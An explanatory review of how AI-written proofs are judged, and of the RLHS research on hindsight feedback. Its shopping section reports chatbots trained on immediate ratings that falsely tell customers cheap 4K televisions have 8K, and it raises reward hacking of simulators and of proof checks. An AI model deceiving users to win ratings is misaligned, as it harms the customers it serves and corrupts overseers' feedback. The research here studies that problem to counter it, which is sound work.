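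- **Conciseness.** A language model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument. The score is the original word count divided by the new one, so a 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5. The proof with the lower score wins if the two scores differ by more than 10%.
- **Computational ease.** A model judge picks whichever of two proofs relies less on heavy algebra and case checking.
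- **Cognitive simplicity.** The judge picks the proof that is easier to follow, with simpler techniques and fewer non-obvious connections.
- **Diversity.** Each model solves a problem four times, and the judge groups the correct solutions by technique. The score is the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of solutions in each group. Four solutions by one technique score 0, and an even split between two techniques scores log 2, or about 0.69.
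- **Adaptivity.** The model must prove the result by a requested technique, as a student might need for an exam. This test uses 445 requests across 237 problems.

Adaptivity is the only quality for which one direction is always better. An expert may want a short proof, while a beginner or somebody translating the proof into Lean may want every detail. A proof with heavy calculation is tiring to read but less likely to leave out a step.

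ProofRank turns the pairwise results into ratings. If two models' ratings differ by d points, the higher-rated one should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), which is 73% when d is 400. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Problems solved | Adaptivity | Conciseness | Cognitive simplicity | Computational ease | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1619 | 1944 | 1256 | 1609 | 1135 |
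| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1484 | 1295 | 1338 | 1566 | 1236 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1431 | 1973 | 1306 | 1636 | 1246 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 1264 | 165 | 1169 | 1027 | 1287 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1049 | 1144 | 1266 | 988 | 1311 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1011 | 1051 | 1215 | 1414 | 1175 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions, compared with 1.4 times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They differ much less in cognitive simplicity, where the highest-rated of the 13 main models would beat the lowest only 65% of the time. Apart from adaptivity, which requires a correct proof, the qualities were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved. Qwen3.5-397B solved few problems but often avoided the brute-force calculation that other models used in geometry.

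ProofRank compares two proofs only if both pass a correctness check, because wrong proofs can look elegant. When the researchers removed this check, Step-3.5-Flash rose from seventh to first in both computational ease and diversity. Its wrong solutions were often high-level arguments that avoided the difficult work. A judge who rewards simplicity without checking correctness would therefore encourage proofs with gaps.

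Asking for a shorter proof can cause the same problem. A mild request for brevity reduced the median model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 10.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points under the strong request. The models tended to skip steps that needed proof or assert them without proving them.

### How well the measures match people's judgements

Three of the study's authors and one outside person with Olympiad experience compared pairs of proofs. For each pair, the agreement between two people counted as 100% if they gave the same answer, 50% if only one had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs. Choosing at random would give at least 50% agreement.

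People agreed with each other 84.8% of the time on computational ease and 80.7% on cognitive simplicity. The model judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched their preferences 82.1% of the time on ease and 85.3% on simplicity. Its agreement fell to about 66% on both when it scored each proof separately from 0 to 10. The sample was small, and the people who designed the measures supplied the human judgements.

People agreed about conciseness only 58.2% of the time, barely better than chance. They noticed different kinds of wordiness and weighed them differently. The automatic measure matched their preferences 59.9% of the time, while choosing the shorter proof matched them 42.3% of the time. So the models differ most in conciseness, the quality that people judged least consistently. The ratio shows how much text a model can remove, but the study did not time anyone reading the proofs, so we don't know how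 much effort the shorter ones save.

The annotators also judged insightfulness, meaning whether a proof introduces ideas that transfer to other problems, and agreed 85.1% of the time. Nobody had tried to use the ideas elsewhere, so this agreement shows only that the annotators made the same predictions. ProofRank does not rate models on insightfulness. Its correlation with cognitive simplicity was only 0.28, so an easy proof is not necessarily insightful.

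### Do language models have their own style of proof?

A proof also depends on which earlier results its author chooses to use. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices by having language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models could cite only Euclid's definitions, starting assumptions and earlier propositions, and they didn't see his proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The human baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid, with its list of references.

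The researchers measured how much two lists of citations overlap by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.68 between Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath's text. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and other starting points, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call Opus's tendency "building from the ground up".

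For example, Heath's proof of Proposition 18 in Book V, which concerns ratios, is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. The AI proof is direct and starts from the definition of proportion. The two proofs have no citations in common.

The comparison of 0.68 with 0.37 is weaker evidence of an AI style than it looks. The higher figure comes from one model repeating the same task, and one mathematician who proved the propositions three times might be just as consistent. The study also includes proofs by only one person, so we don't know how much two people's citations would overlap.

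The overlap also depends on the length of the citation lists. The models had to record everything they used, while Heath often leaves basic assumptions unstated. If Heath cites three results and a model cites the same three plus five basic facts, the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375, even though the argument may be identical. Heath's text has about 4 citations per proposition and Opus's proofs have about 8, so the overlap would be only about a half even if Opus had cited everything Heath did.

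The models departed from Euclid in different ways. An AI judge classified nearly 73% of Opus's proofs as following the same logical path as Heath's, with the same citations or a different level of detail. 7% of Fable's proofs took a different path, compared with 35% of GPT-6 Astra's.

There is better evidence that the models tend to start from basics. Even when the researchers counted only citations from one proposition to another, the models cited earlier propositions than Heath did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, established propositions had almost no effect on how closely its citations matched his. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could affect readers, because a proof that rebuilds known results takes longer to follow, but they did not test this on readers.

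The check for errors also showed how a reference proof can mislead a judge. Experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that the AI judge had reported in Opus's 1,395 proofs. The other three were false alarms on propositions about square numbers. The judge had faulted the proofs for leaving out cubes, which Heath's reference proofs cover but the propositions do not require.

These results are weak evidence about research proofs. Euclid's system is a closed list of 607 numbered statements, while a researcher has to search a large literature and decide which results apply. Euclid's proofs were probably also in the models' training data, which could explain some of the shared arguments. In First Proof, the referees found nearly the opposite at the hardest steps, where models cited sources for results that those sources did not contain. A useful follow-up would give several mathematicians and several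 models the same recent lemmas and the same library of papers.

### Repairing and rewriting proofs about Banach spaces

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes the work needed to turn a model's research proof into one that people can use. It presents solutions to five open problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces of vectors, often with infinitely many dimensions, where every vector has a length. People chose the problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex found the proofs.

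One problem asks whether every infinite-dimensional complex space contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 that stay at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε above zero, even when any of the vectors are multiplied by complex numbers of size 1. Mathematicians could already keep the distances above 1, but the excess could shrink towards zero. The model found two proofs that the vectors can always be chosen to keep the excess above a fixed ε.

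For four of the five problems, the model's original proof was essentially correct. Acuaviva and Acuaviva spent most of their time on presentation, but they also fixed small errors, a misattributed theorem and imprecise citations. The model had called some steps "immediate" that still needed checking.

The fifth proof needed much more work. It concerned whether a certain space is primary, which means that whenever you split it into two suitable parts, one of them has the same structure as the whole. The model had the right plan and most of the technical details, but it only sketched some arguments and used terms before defining them. The mathematicians reorganised the proof and filled in the missing parts. The finished version is about 50 pages long, while the other four are 9 to 19 pages each.

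Acuaviva and Acuaviva found it much easier to generate plausible arguments than to verify them. They checked the five proofs by reading them and did not formalise them in Lean. They chose which results to present, so four of the five proofs being nearly correct is not a success rate. In early trials they ran, newer models seemed to write more clearly, which could reduce the editing needed.

The fourth problem shows that people can sometimes tell in advance that a result will be useful. A standard construction sends certain maps through an intermediate space, and Kevin Beanland wanted to know when that space can have a basis, a kind of infinite coordinate system. An earlier proof of one special case had led to a new theorem about a family of maps, and the lack of a general result was the main obstacle to extending that theory. Now that the general result is proved, researchers can use it to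 extend the theory without reusing the method of its proof.

### Does a theorem need a proof that people understand?

In his October 2026 slides, *Math 2.0*, Terence Tao argues that solving problems is only a proxy for more valuable, longer-term goals. He says the proxy worked while proofs were scarce, because finding one usually required expertise. Now that AI has made proofs abundant, he considers further "blind optimization" of problem solving harmful to mathematics. An open letter from 25 Fields Medalists, quoted by Li and colleagues, similarly argues that conceptual understanding should be the main goal.

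Part of Tao's concern is that if a model solves an open problem too soon, mathematicians may never explore the other routes. The Indian Express reports that he compares open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so even a beautifully written proof would not make up for the lost exploration.

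In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Tao's practical test of success is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. A judge can use this test soon after a proof appears, without waiting for later work. The Riemann proof would probably not pass yet, since even Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it. The test depends on the speaker as well as the proof, so a failure may mean only that nobody has had time to study the proof.

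Others put more weight on the theorem itself. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that the main mathematical value of a proved and responsibly verified theorem should not depend on whether a person or an AI system found it. Michael Freedman, another Fields Medalist at the Stanford symposium, said that verified proofs of important results that mathematicians do not understand would be among "the most fascinating and exciting events".

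A theorem is most clearly valuable when people already know what they want to do with it. Many papers in number theory prove results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis. A correct Lean proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption, even if nobody ever read the proof. But knowing that the hypothesis is true wouldn't give mathematicians a method for the next problem.

The case for usefulness is weaker when a result is obscure and nobody was waiting for it. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a satirical guest post on Tao's blog, mocks OpenAI's October release as a list of barely readable facts that might be true. That criticism would be unfair to OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which other researchers have already built on.

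None of these supporters of AI results dismisses understanding. Acuaviva and Acuaviva count clear ideas and exposition as part of a theorem's lasting value. They compare unexplained proofs to software that no person ever understood, which can be hard to repair or extend even if its code is public. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call the growth of mathematical knowledge through AI "extremely exciting", but think the main challenge is preserving people's ability to develop, understand and communicate mathematics.

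The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to reward. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* ranks people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others above those who use AI to find it. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao suggests that machines could build libraries of rough proofs and people could refine them.

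## Ratings given before and after the outcome in simulated shops

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what a language model learns if shoppers rate its advice before they unpack what they bought, and whether rating it afterwards works better. Ratings of proofs can raise a similar problem, because mathematicians may find out how useful a proof is only when they try to build on it.

### A television without the promised screen

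In one example, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The shop has three models, at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot can also see the features. All three are 4K, but the chatbot says the two cheaper ones have 8K. The customer buys the cheapest and is pleased to have saved $465.

If the shop asks for a rating at this moment, the customer will probably give a high one, because they believe the chatbot and won't discover the problem until the television arrives. An honest chatbot would have said that none of the three was suitable, and the customer would have left with nothing, perhaps a little disappointed, so an immediate rating can favour the false answer.

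Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Liang and colleagues point out that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and that what the chatbot says influences their prediction. A model can therefore get better ratings by misleading people.

### What the theorem guarantees

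Their proposed remedy is hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing what happened. The theory describes an interaction and its consequences as a series of steps, each with a value to the user between r_min and r_max. The true utility is the sum of these values, with each value multiplied by γ, a number below 1, once for every step into the future.

A rater who sees only N steps of the aftermath misses the rest. When the rater compares two chatbots, the missing part can change the difference in their utility by at most

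E = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The theorem also assumes that the rater usually prefers the better outcome, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. If one chatbot's true utility is higher by d, a rater who saw everything would prefer it with probability σ(βd), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures the rater's consistency. With N steps of hindsight, the probability lies between σ(β(d − E)) and σ(β(d + E)).

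The table shows this calculation for invented values (γ = 0.9, step values from −1 to 1, β = 1 and d = 1). A rater who saw everything would choose the better chatbot 73% of the time.

| Steps seen afterwards | Largest possible error E | Chance of choosing the better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 23% to 96% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

With enough hindsight, the ratings become almost as good as those of someone who saw every consequence. The theorem does not guarantee that a little hindsight is better than none, since a rater who sees 20 steps ahead could still usually pick the worse chatbot. It also assumes that raters value each outcome correctly once they see it.

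Liang and colleagues argue that the result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, which it uses to predict what will happen. The system has to predict accurately but doesn't have to be honest with customers. For example, a chatbot may tell a customer that a television has 8K resolution when its product data show 4K. If the same system then simulates the delivery from those data, the customer finds a 4K television and gives a low rating.

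However, a simulation can only expose a claim that contradicts the information the system has. If the product data wrongly list the television as 8K, the simulated customer will be satisfied even though the real one will not be. Developers would also have to keep the simulator out of training, because a system rewarded for high ratings could learn to simulate happy customers.

### How the training works

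Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) adds one step to ordinary training, the third in this list:

1. The program picks a customer's requirements and a set of products, and gives the chatbot its instructions.
2. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys something or leaves.
3. The program simulates what happens next. For example, the customer learns whether the television has 8K.
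4. The customer gives feedback. In the shopping experiments, the customer visited two shops and chose the one with the more satisfactory service.
5. The program adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer during training. The researchers used two main methods for the last step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the customer's choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its new answers get higher predicted scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Both methods limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour.

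The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. Immediate feedback was given without the simulation. With partial hindsight, customers learned about the product they had bought. With full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle", they learned about all the products on offer.

### High ratings for bad purchases

The researchers also scored how well each customer had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored 1 if price did not matter. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

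During PPO training on immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B's ratings rose while the customers' true utility fell. By the end, the average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about 4.9 out of 5), but the average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

Partial hindsight kept the ratings high and raised the average utility to 0.18. Full hindsight brought ratings and utility even closer together. The researchers found the same pattern with DPO and with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, although immediate feedback did less damage under DPO. This may be because PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new answers, which gives it more chances to find claims that customers wrongly believe.

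Training also affected the chatbots' truthfulness outside shopping. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models, the chatbots trained on immediate feedback did worse than before training, and those trained with hindsight did better. Liang and colleagues' July 2026 version adds two more tests of truthfulness and reliability, HaluEval and TrustLLM, on which RLHS again beat the alternatives. It also covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and reports substantial improvements over RLHF in these two settings and in shopping.

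The shop is close to a worst case for immediate feedback, because the customer can learn what each product does only from the chatbot. A customer who could read the label would catch many false claims before rating the service, so seeing the outcome first would help less. The models are also small and old by late 2026 standards, and the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

### Two hundred human shoppers

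To test the chatbots on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate feedback, and ten used a version trained with partial hindsight. Both versions were trained with DPO.

Participants learned what they needed to buy, asked about features and prices, and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it. The table gives the averages, and the regret rate is the share of returns.

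| Chatbot trained with | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots had almost the same rating, so anyone choosing by rating would have had no reason to prefer the one that led to much better purchases.

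The experiment's design caused part of the later drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The researchers told people they needed a feature, then told many of them they had not got it, so a lower rating was the obvious response. The difference in true utility is stronger evidence because it depends on what people bought rather than how they rated the service.

The reported p-value for that difference, 4 × 10⁻⁸, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 200 participants were independent. People in the same scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question read the same answer, so the ten scenarios are a better guide to the sample size. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80% of the scenarios and the other chatbot in none. If that means eight scenarios against zero, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. The improvement is probably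 real, but ten scenarios provide little evidence of how large it would be for other products.

The researchers also checked whether the simulated customer behaved like a person. In ten further scenarios, each with 30 participants, the model always preferred the same shop as the human majority, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matching shop preferences out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. Comparing the model with the majority also ignores the people who disagreed, some of whom might have noticed a problem that the others missed.

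### When the buyer cannot see what went wrong

Hindsight helps only if the rater can recognise a bad outcome. This is easy in the simulated shop because the customer learns directly whether the product has the feature. Even so, a rater with partial hindsight can miss a misleading answer.

The researchers describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, although the purchase scored only 0.81. Full hindsight would have revealed the cheaper machine. Partial hindsight also doesn't directly penalize a chatbot for wrongly telling customers that nothing suits them, because customers who don't buy anything get no new information.

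Outside a simulated shop, outcomes are harder to interpret. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ended, and again when they received an email that seemed to be about the same subject. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

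Of the ratings that changed, 32 of 40 trust ratings and 20 of 23 accuracy ratings fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this and revised the rating. Another participant raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject.

Both of these people had found information about whether the answer was right. Other outcomes are more ambiguous. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe and was disappointed with the meal, but either the recipe or the cooking could have been at fault. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck, and a rater who looks only at the result would give a low rating to an answer the chatbot should give again.

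The statistical evidence is weak. The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but the researchers tested five qualities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five p-values would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The clarity result also suggests that the tests used very few data points. All 29 clarity ratings that changed went down, yet the p-value was 0.068. Twenty-nine independent changes in the same direction would have given a far smaller p-value, so the test may have compared averages for a handful of people.

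Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the second ratings were more accurate. People may have changed their expectations, or shown hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was predictable. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys drew attention to how often the chatbot simply agreed. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some people to rate an answer again after the same delay without learning anything about the outcome.

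### Where a simulation has to be accurate

A program can simulate the delivery of a television just by looking up its resolution. Simulating the results of advice about health or education requires predictions about people, and language models can be poor at imitating them.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) had models play students who each had a particular misconception. A real student should respond more to feedback that addresses their misconception than to feedback about a different one. The simulated students responded almost equally to both, and tended to drop the false belief and solve the problem from scratch. A simulated customer that did the same would stop believing a chatbot's false claim at the slightest hint, which would make misleading advice look less harmful than it is.

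The choice of simulator can change the results considerably. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) discusses earlier work in which medical AI systems' scores changed substantially when researchers replaced one simulated patient with another. It also describes a simulator whose patient profiles include the final diagnosis. Such a simulator could reveal clues a doctor would not have had at the time, so a system might learn to rely on information that real patients cannot provide.

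Training on simulated people can still be useful. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model on simulated patients. After training, the model missed far fewer warning signs in a test designed to provoke mistakes, but it still failed in some cases where patients hid an acute risk behind harmless complaints. According to the study, simulated tests can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. In the shopping results, the ranking of RLHS above RLHF is likewise more trustworthy than the exact gap between their utilities of 0.18 and −0.71.

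A simulated outcome may also add nothing to what the judge already knows. *Augur* (2026), which simulates reactions to changes in products and policies, tested this on 50 past decisions. Four language models judged each decision from its title alone, then again with a simulated account of how people would react. The researchers decided beforehand to count the simulation as helpful only if it raised average accuracy by at least 6 percentage points (three decisions out of 50) and if, for most of the models, it corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

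The simulation did not meet that standard. It helped most when the title gave the models little information, and was redundant when they could already infer the answer. This pattern needs confirmation because the rule fixed in advance did not cover it and there were only 50 decisions. But it fits the shopping experiments, where customers knew almost nothing about the products before they rated the service and hindsight made a large difference.

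### Waiting for the outcome

An early workshop version of *RLHS* includes a theoretical analysis of the hindsight people gain if developers ask for feedback later. Waiting works well for a restaurant recommendation, which can be judged the same evening, or for a television that arrives within days. But a student may need months to find out whether a course was worth taking, and longer to learn whether it helped them get a job. By then the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

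Long delays also make the original advice harder to remember. In the browser study, a record of visited pages helped participants reflect on the information they had consulted, the alternatives they had considered and where their understanding had changed. Two weeks was too short to observe the results of most career or financial decisions.

Simulating the outcome removes the wait for it. By the theorem, the possible error from missing consequences shrinks as the simulation looks further ahead, but the simulation's predictions are also likely to become less accurate. For advice with distant consequences, a long simulation may replace the rater's bad guess about the future with the model's.

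### Follow-up studies

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found further evidence that RLHF makes language models indifferent to the truth. However, it used the Llama models that Liang and colleagues had already trained on immediate feedback, so it adds evidence about how those models behave but does not show that another team would get the same result by repeating the training.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a different way of using hindsight, in which a program assigns credit to the individual steps of an AI agent's work. The researchers trained two versions of a small model further, one with information about the outcome and one without it. Both versions solved 77 of 128 test tasks at the start. After three rounds of training, the version with hindsight solved 72 and the other solved 70. After six rounds, the version with hindsight solved 70 and the other solved 72.

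This is not strong evidence against hindsight. Both versions got slightly worse, and they never differed by more than two tasks. In the version with hindsight, only 7 of 96 groups of attempts contained any variation in reward, so the rewards provided little signal for training. The researchers ran each version only once and say they cannot rule out a meaningful effect.

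## Whether later knowledge would improve the judging of proofs

A proof is right or wrong from the day someone writes it, but no later event is guaranteed to show which. Mathematicians may get further evidence within hours, after decades or never, and some of that evidence has little bearing on whether the proof is correct.

### What counts as an outcome

| Later event | What it shows | What it leaves open |
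|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the theorem | The proof contains an error | Where the error is, and whether a weaker theorem survives |
| Formal proof of the theorem | The formal statement is true | Whether the original prose argument works |
| Published reference solution | The theorem is true, if that solution is correct | Whether a different argument also works |
| Withdrawal | The authors no longer stand by the manuscript | Whether they or someone else can repair it |
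| Reuse by other mathematicians | Somebody needed the result or the method | Whether they checked the proof |

Reuse of a result is better evidence that it is useful than that it is correct. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes a wrong result in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. It also discusses mistakes by prominent mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years after publication.

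A formal check can come sooner, but it may take far more work than the original proof. Epoch AI reports that the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that the paper could cite but Lean's library did not yet contain.

Sometimes the only outcome is that nobody reports an error. Suppose 80% of accepted proofs are correct, and readers find 30% of the fatal errors within a year. A proof that survives the year is then correct with probability

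0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 85%

A year of silence has raised confidence by only five percentage points.

### Revising a verdict, teaching a judge, training a model

People can use what they later learn about a proof to revise their verdict on it, to judge new proofs better, or to train a model. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

The easiest use of later knowledge is to revise a verdict. Once someone finds a valid counterexample, anyone can reject the proof without understanding it. A reference solution also helps, as grading experiments with o3 and other model judges showed. The solutions in those experiments already existed, but the referee of a new result may have to wait for one. By then, other people may have decided whether to build on the proof.

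To judge new proofs better, people have to learn something that applies to more than one proof. A referee learns little about the next proof from hearing that the last one failed because of a wrong sign. But if referees hear that models often cite sources for results those sources do not contain, they can start checking citations at the hardest steps.

Developers who train a model on the later outcomes of its proofs must decide how to count proofs that nobody has faulted. If they reward all of these, the model may learn to write errors that are hard to find, or proofs so tedious that nobody finishes them. Rewarding only proofs that Lean accepts is stricter, but Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. A participant in the Lean community's chat archive wrote that formalisation could help a system that had attempted Erdős problems separate its 137 fundamentally flawed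 solutions from its 63 technically correct ones, but would not help much in deciding which were interesting.

Developers can also train on expert labels, such as those Dekoninck and colleagues collected for more than 5,000 proofs. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but the labels are immediate feedback from people who had just read the proof.

### Public forums

The alternative to waiting for later knowledge is a marketplace-style check, in which users, voters, bounty hunters or bettors judge a proof when it is offered. Mathematicians have long done this informally on public forums.

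In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (2013), Martin and Pease examined 100 group theory questions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Users answered 78% of the questions reasonably well and gave partial or helpful answers to another 12%. In 37% of the discussions, someone acknowledged and corrected an error.

Martin and Pease did not know how many errors the discussions contained, so the 37% is not a detection rate. The users might have corrected nearly all of the errors or only half. The task was also easier than refereeing. Most answers passed on something the writer already knew and other users could readily check, whereas a new 50-page proof may contain dozens of steps that nobody has seen before.

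CrowdMath is a forum where school and university students work on open problems with mentors. The paper *CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) traces the discussions of 164 results from the opening question to the completed proof. Sixteen of these discussions include a claimed proof with a significant error, and sixteen include a post that identifies such an error.

The researchers selected discussions that ended in an accepted proof, so the apparently perfect detection may result from that selection. A thread that participants abandoned after a wrong proof would not appear. If everyone had accepted a wrong proof and the annotators had also missed the error, the discussion would count as a success.

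### Preference votes

Voting is much quicker than a forum discussion. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence it. The paper argues that voters' standards have risen over time, so votes from different years may not be comparable.

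Users' votes can come close to expert preferences. In *VisionArena* (2024), which concerns conversations about images, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were excluded, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. But the experts were also stating preferences, so the comparison does not show how often either group would recognise an invalid proof.

People may even prefer a false answer. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants each completed five surveys that offered a falsehood and an uninformative truth, and they preferred the falsehood in 68% of the 400 responses. The researchers then asked them to verify sentences from the answer they had chosen, and 85% of the responses from those who had picked the falsehood were correct. Many of them could apparently judge the facts when asked to, so the wording of the question matters. The reported p-value treats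 the 400 responses as independent although each person gave five, but the preference is large.

A vote between two proofs could go wrong in the same way. One might be a proof of only a special case, labeled as such, while the other is presented as a full proof but contains a false lemma. Voters who want a solution may choose the second. Asking them which proof is valid would be better than asking which they prefer, but they would still need to find the false lemma.

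A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows that knowledge of the subject helps people judge responses. Among 50 cases, 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those responses contained an error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up.

Open voting also attracts people who do not try. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, adversarial votes meant to promote a particular model, and arbitrary votes between answers that are hard to tell apart. If attentive voters picked the valid proof 80% of the time and 30% of all voters chose at random, the average voter would be right 71% of the time. With enough votes, the majority would still be right despite the random votes, but adding votes would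 not help if most attentive voters had missed a flaw.

### Bounties and bets

A bounty gives people a reason to do difficult work. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős offered prizes for solutions to his problems, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars. These prizes reward finding a proof, but someone still has to check it.

*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying for the checking as well. In its protocol, SPRIG, an author publishes an outline of a proof and stakes money on it. Anyone who doubts a step can pay to challenge it, and the author must then supply more detail. Challenges can continue until the disputed part is a formal proof that a computer can check. The loser of a dispute forfeits money to the other side, which discourages both bad proofs and frivolous challenges.

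A proof can still survive because challenging it does not pay. Suppose a successful challenge earns $100, a failed one costs $50, and preparing either takes $30 worth of work. If q is the chance that the step is wrong, a challenger breaks even when

100q − 50(1 − q) − 30 = 0

This gives a q of about 53%, so a reader who thinks a step has a 40% chance of being wrong will not challenge it, even though nobody should rely on such a proof. Larger rewards would attract more challenges but cost more. Carré and colleagues analyse how rational participants would behave in a simplified version, but they do not test whether real participants find errors.

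Prediction markets turn bets into a probability. In an example from *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), Alice bets 50 units that Bob will not have a proof of a statement by a deadline, and Bob bets 10 that he will. Bob breaks even if his chance of winning is 10/60, so the bets imply a probability of one in six. If Daria secretly finds a proof, she will want to bet as much as she can, which pushes the implied probability towards 1. A rise in that probability can therefore be a sign that somebody has a proof they have not yet published.

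In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out that markets on mathematical statements often predict whether someone will prove a statement rather than whether it is true. They propose a different kind of bet to address this.

The price of a bet that readers will find an error in a published proof by a set date would understate the chance that the proof is wrong, because readers could miss an error until after that date. If a proof has a 40% chance of being wrong, and readers would find the flaw within a year half the time, then a share that pays $1 for a flaw found within the year is worth 20 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance of an error would estimate 20% instead of 40%.

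No published study appears to have measured how accurately votes, bounties or prediction markets judge proofs, or compared any such check with hindsight feedback. Indirect evidence comes from experiments in which people learned the results of other kinds of decisions.

### Do people learn from outcomes?

Researchers have seldom tested whether learning the correct answers afterwards improves people's judgment when they work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only 10 had conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case, and none varied this feedback experimentally. The paper also cites a separate survey in which only 6 of 124 studies gave such feedback.

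Berger and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how a person with AI compared with whichever of the two did better alone. Without feedback the combination did slightly worse (−0.17), and with feedback slightly better (0.12). The estimated effect of feedback was 0.34, but with a 95% range of −0.01 to 0.69.

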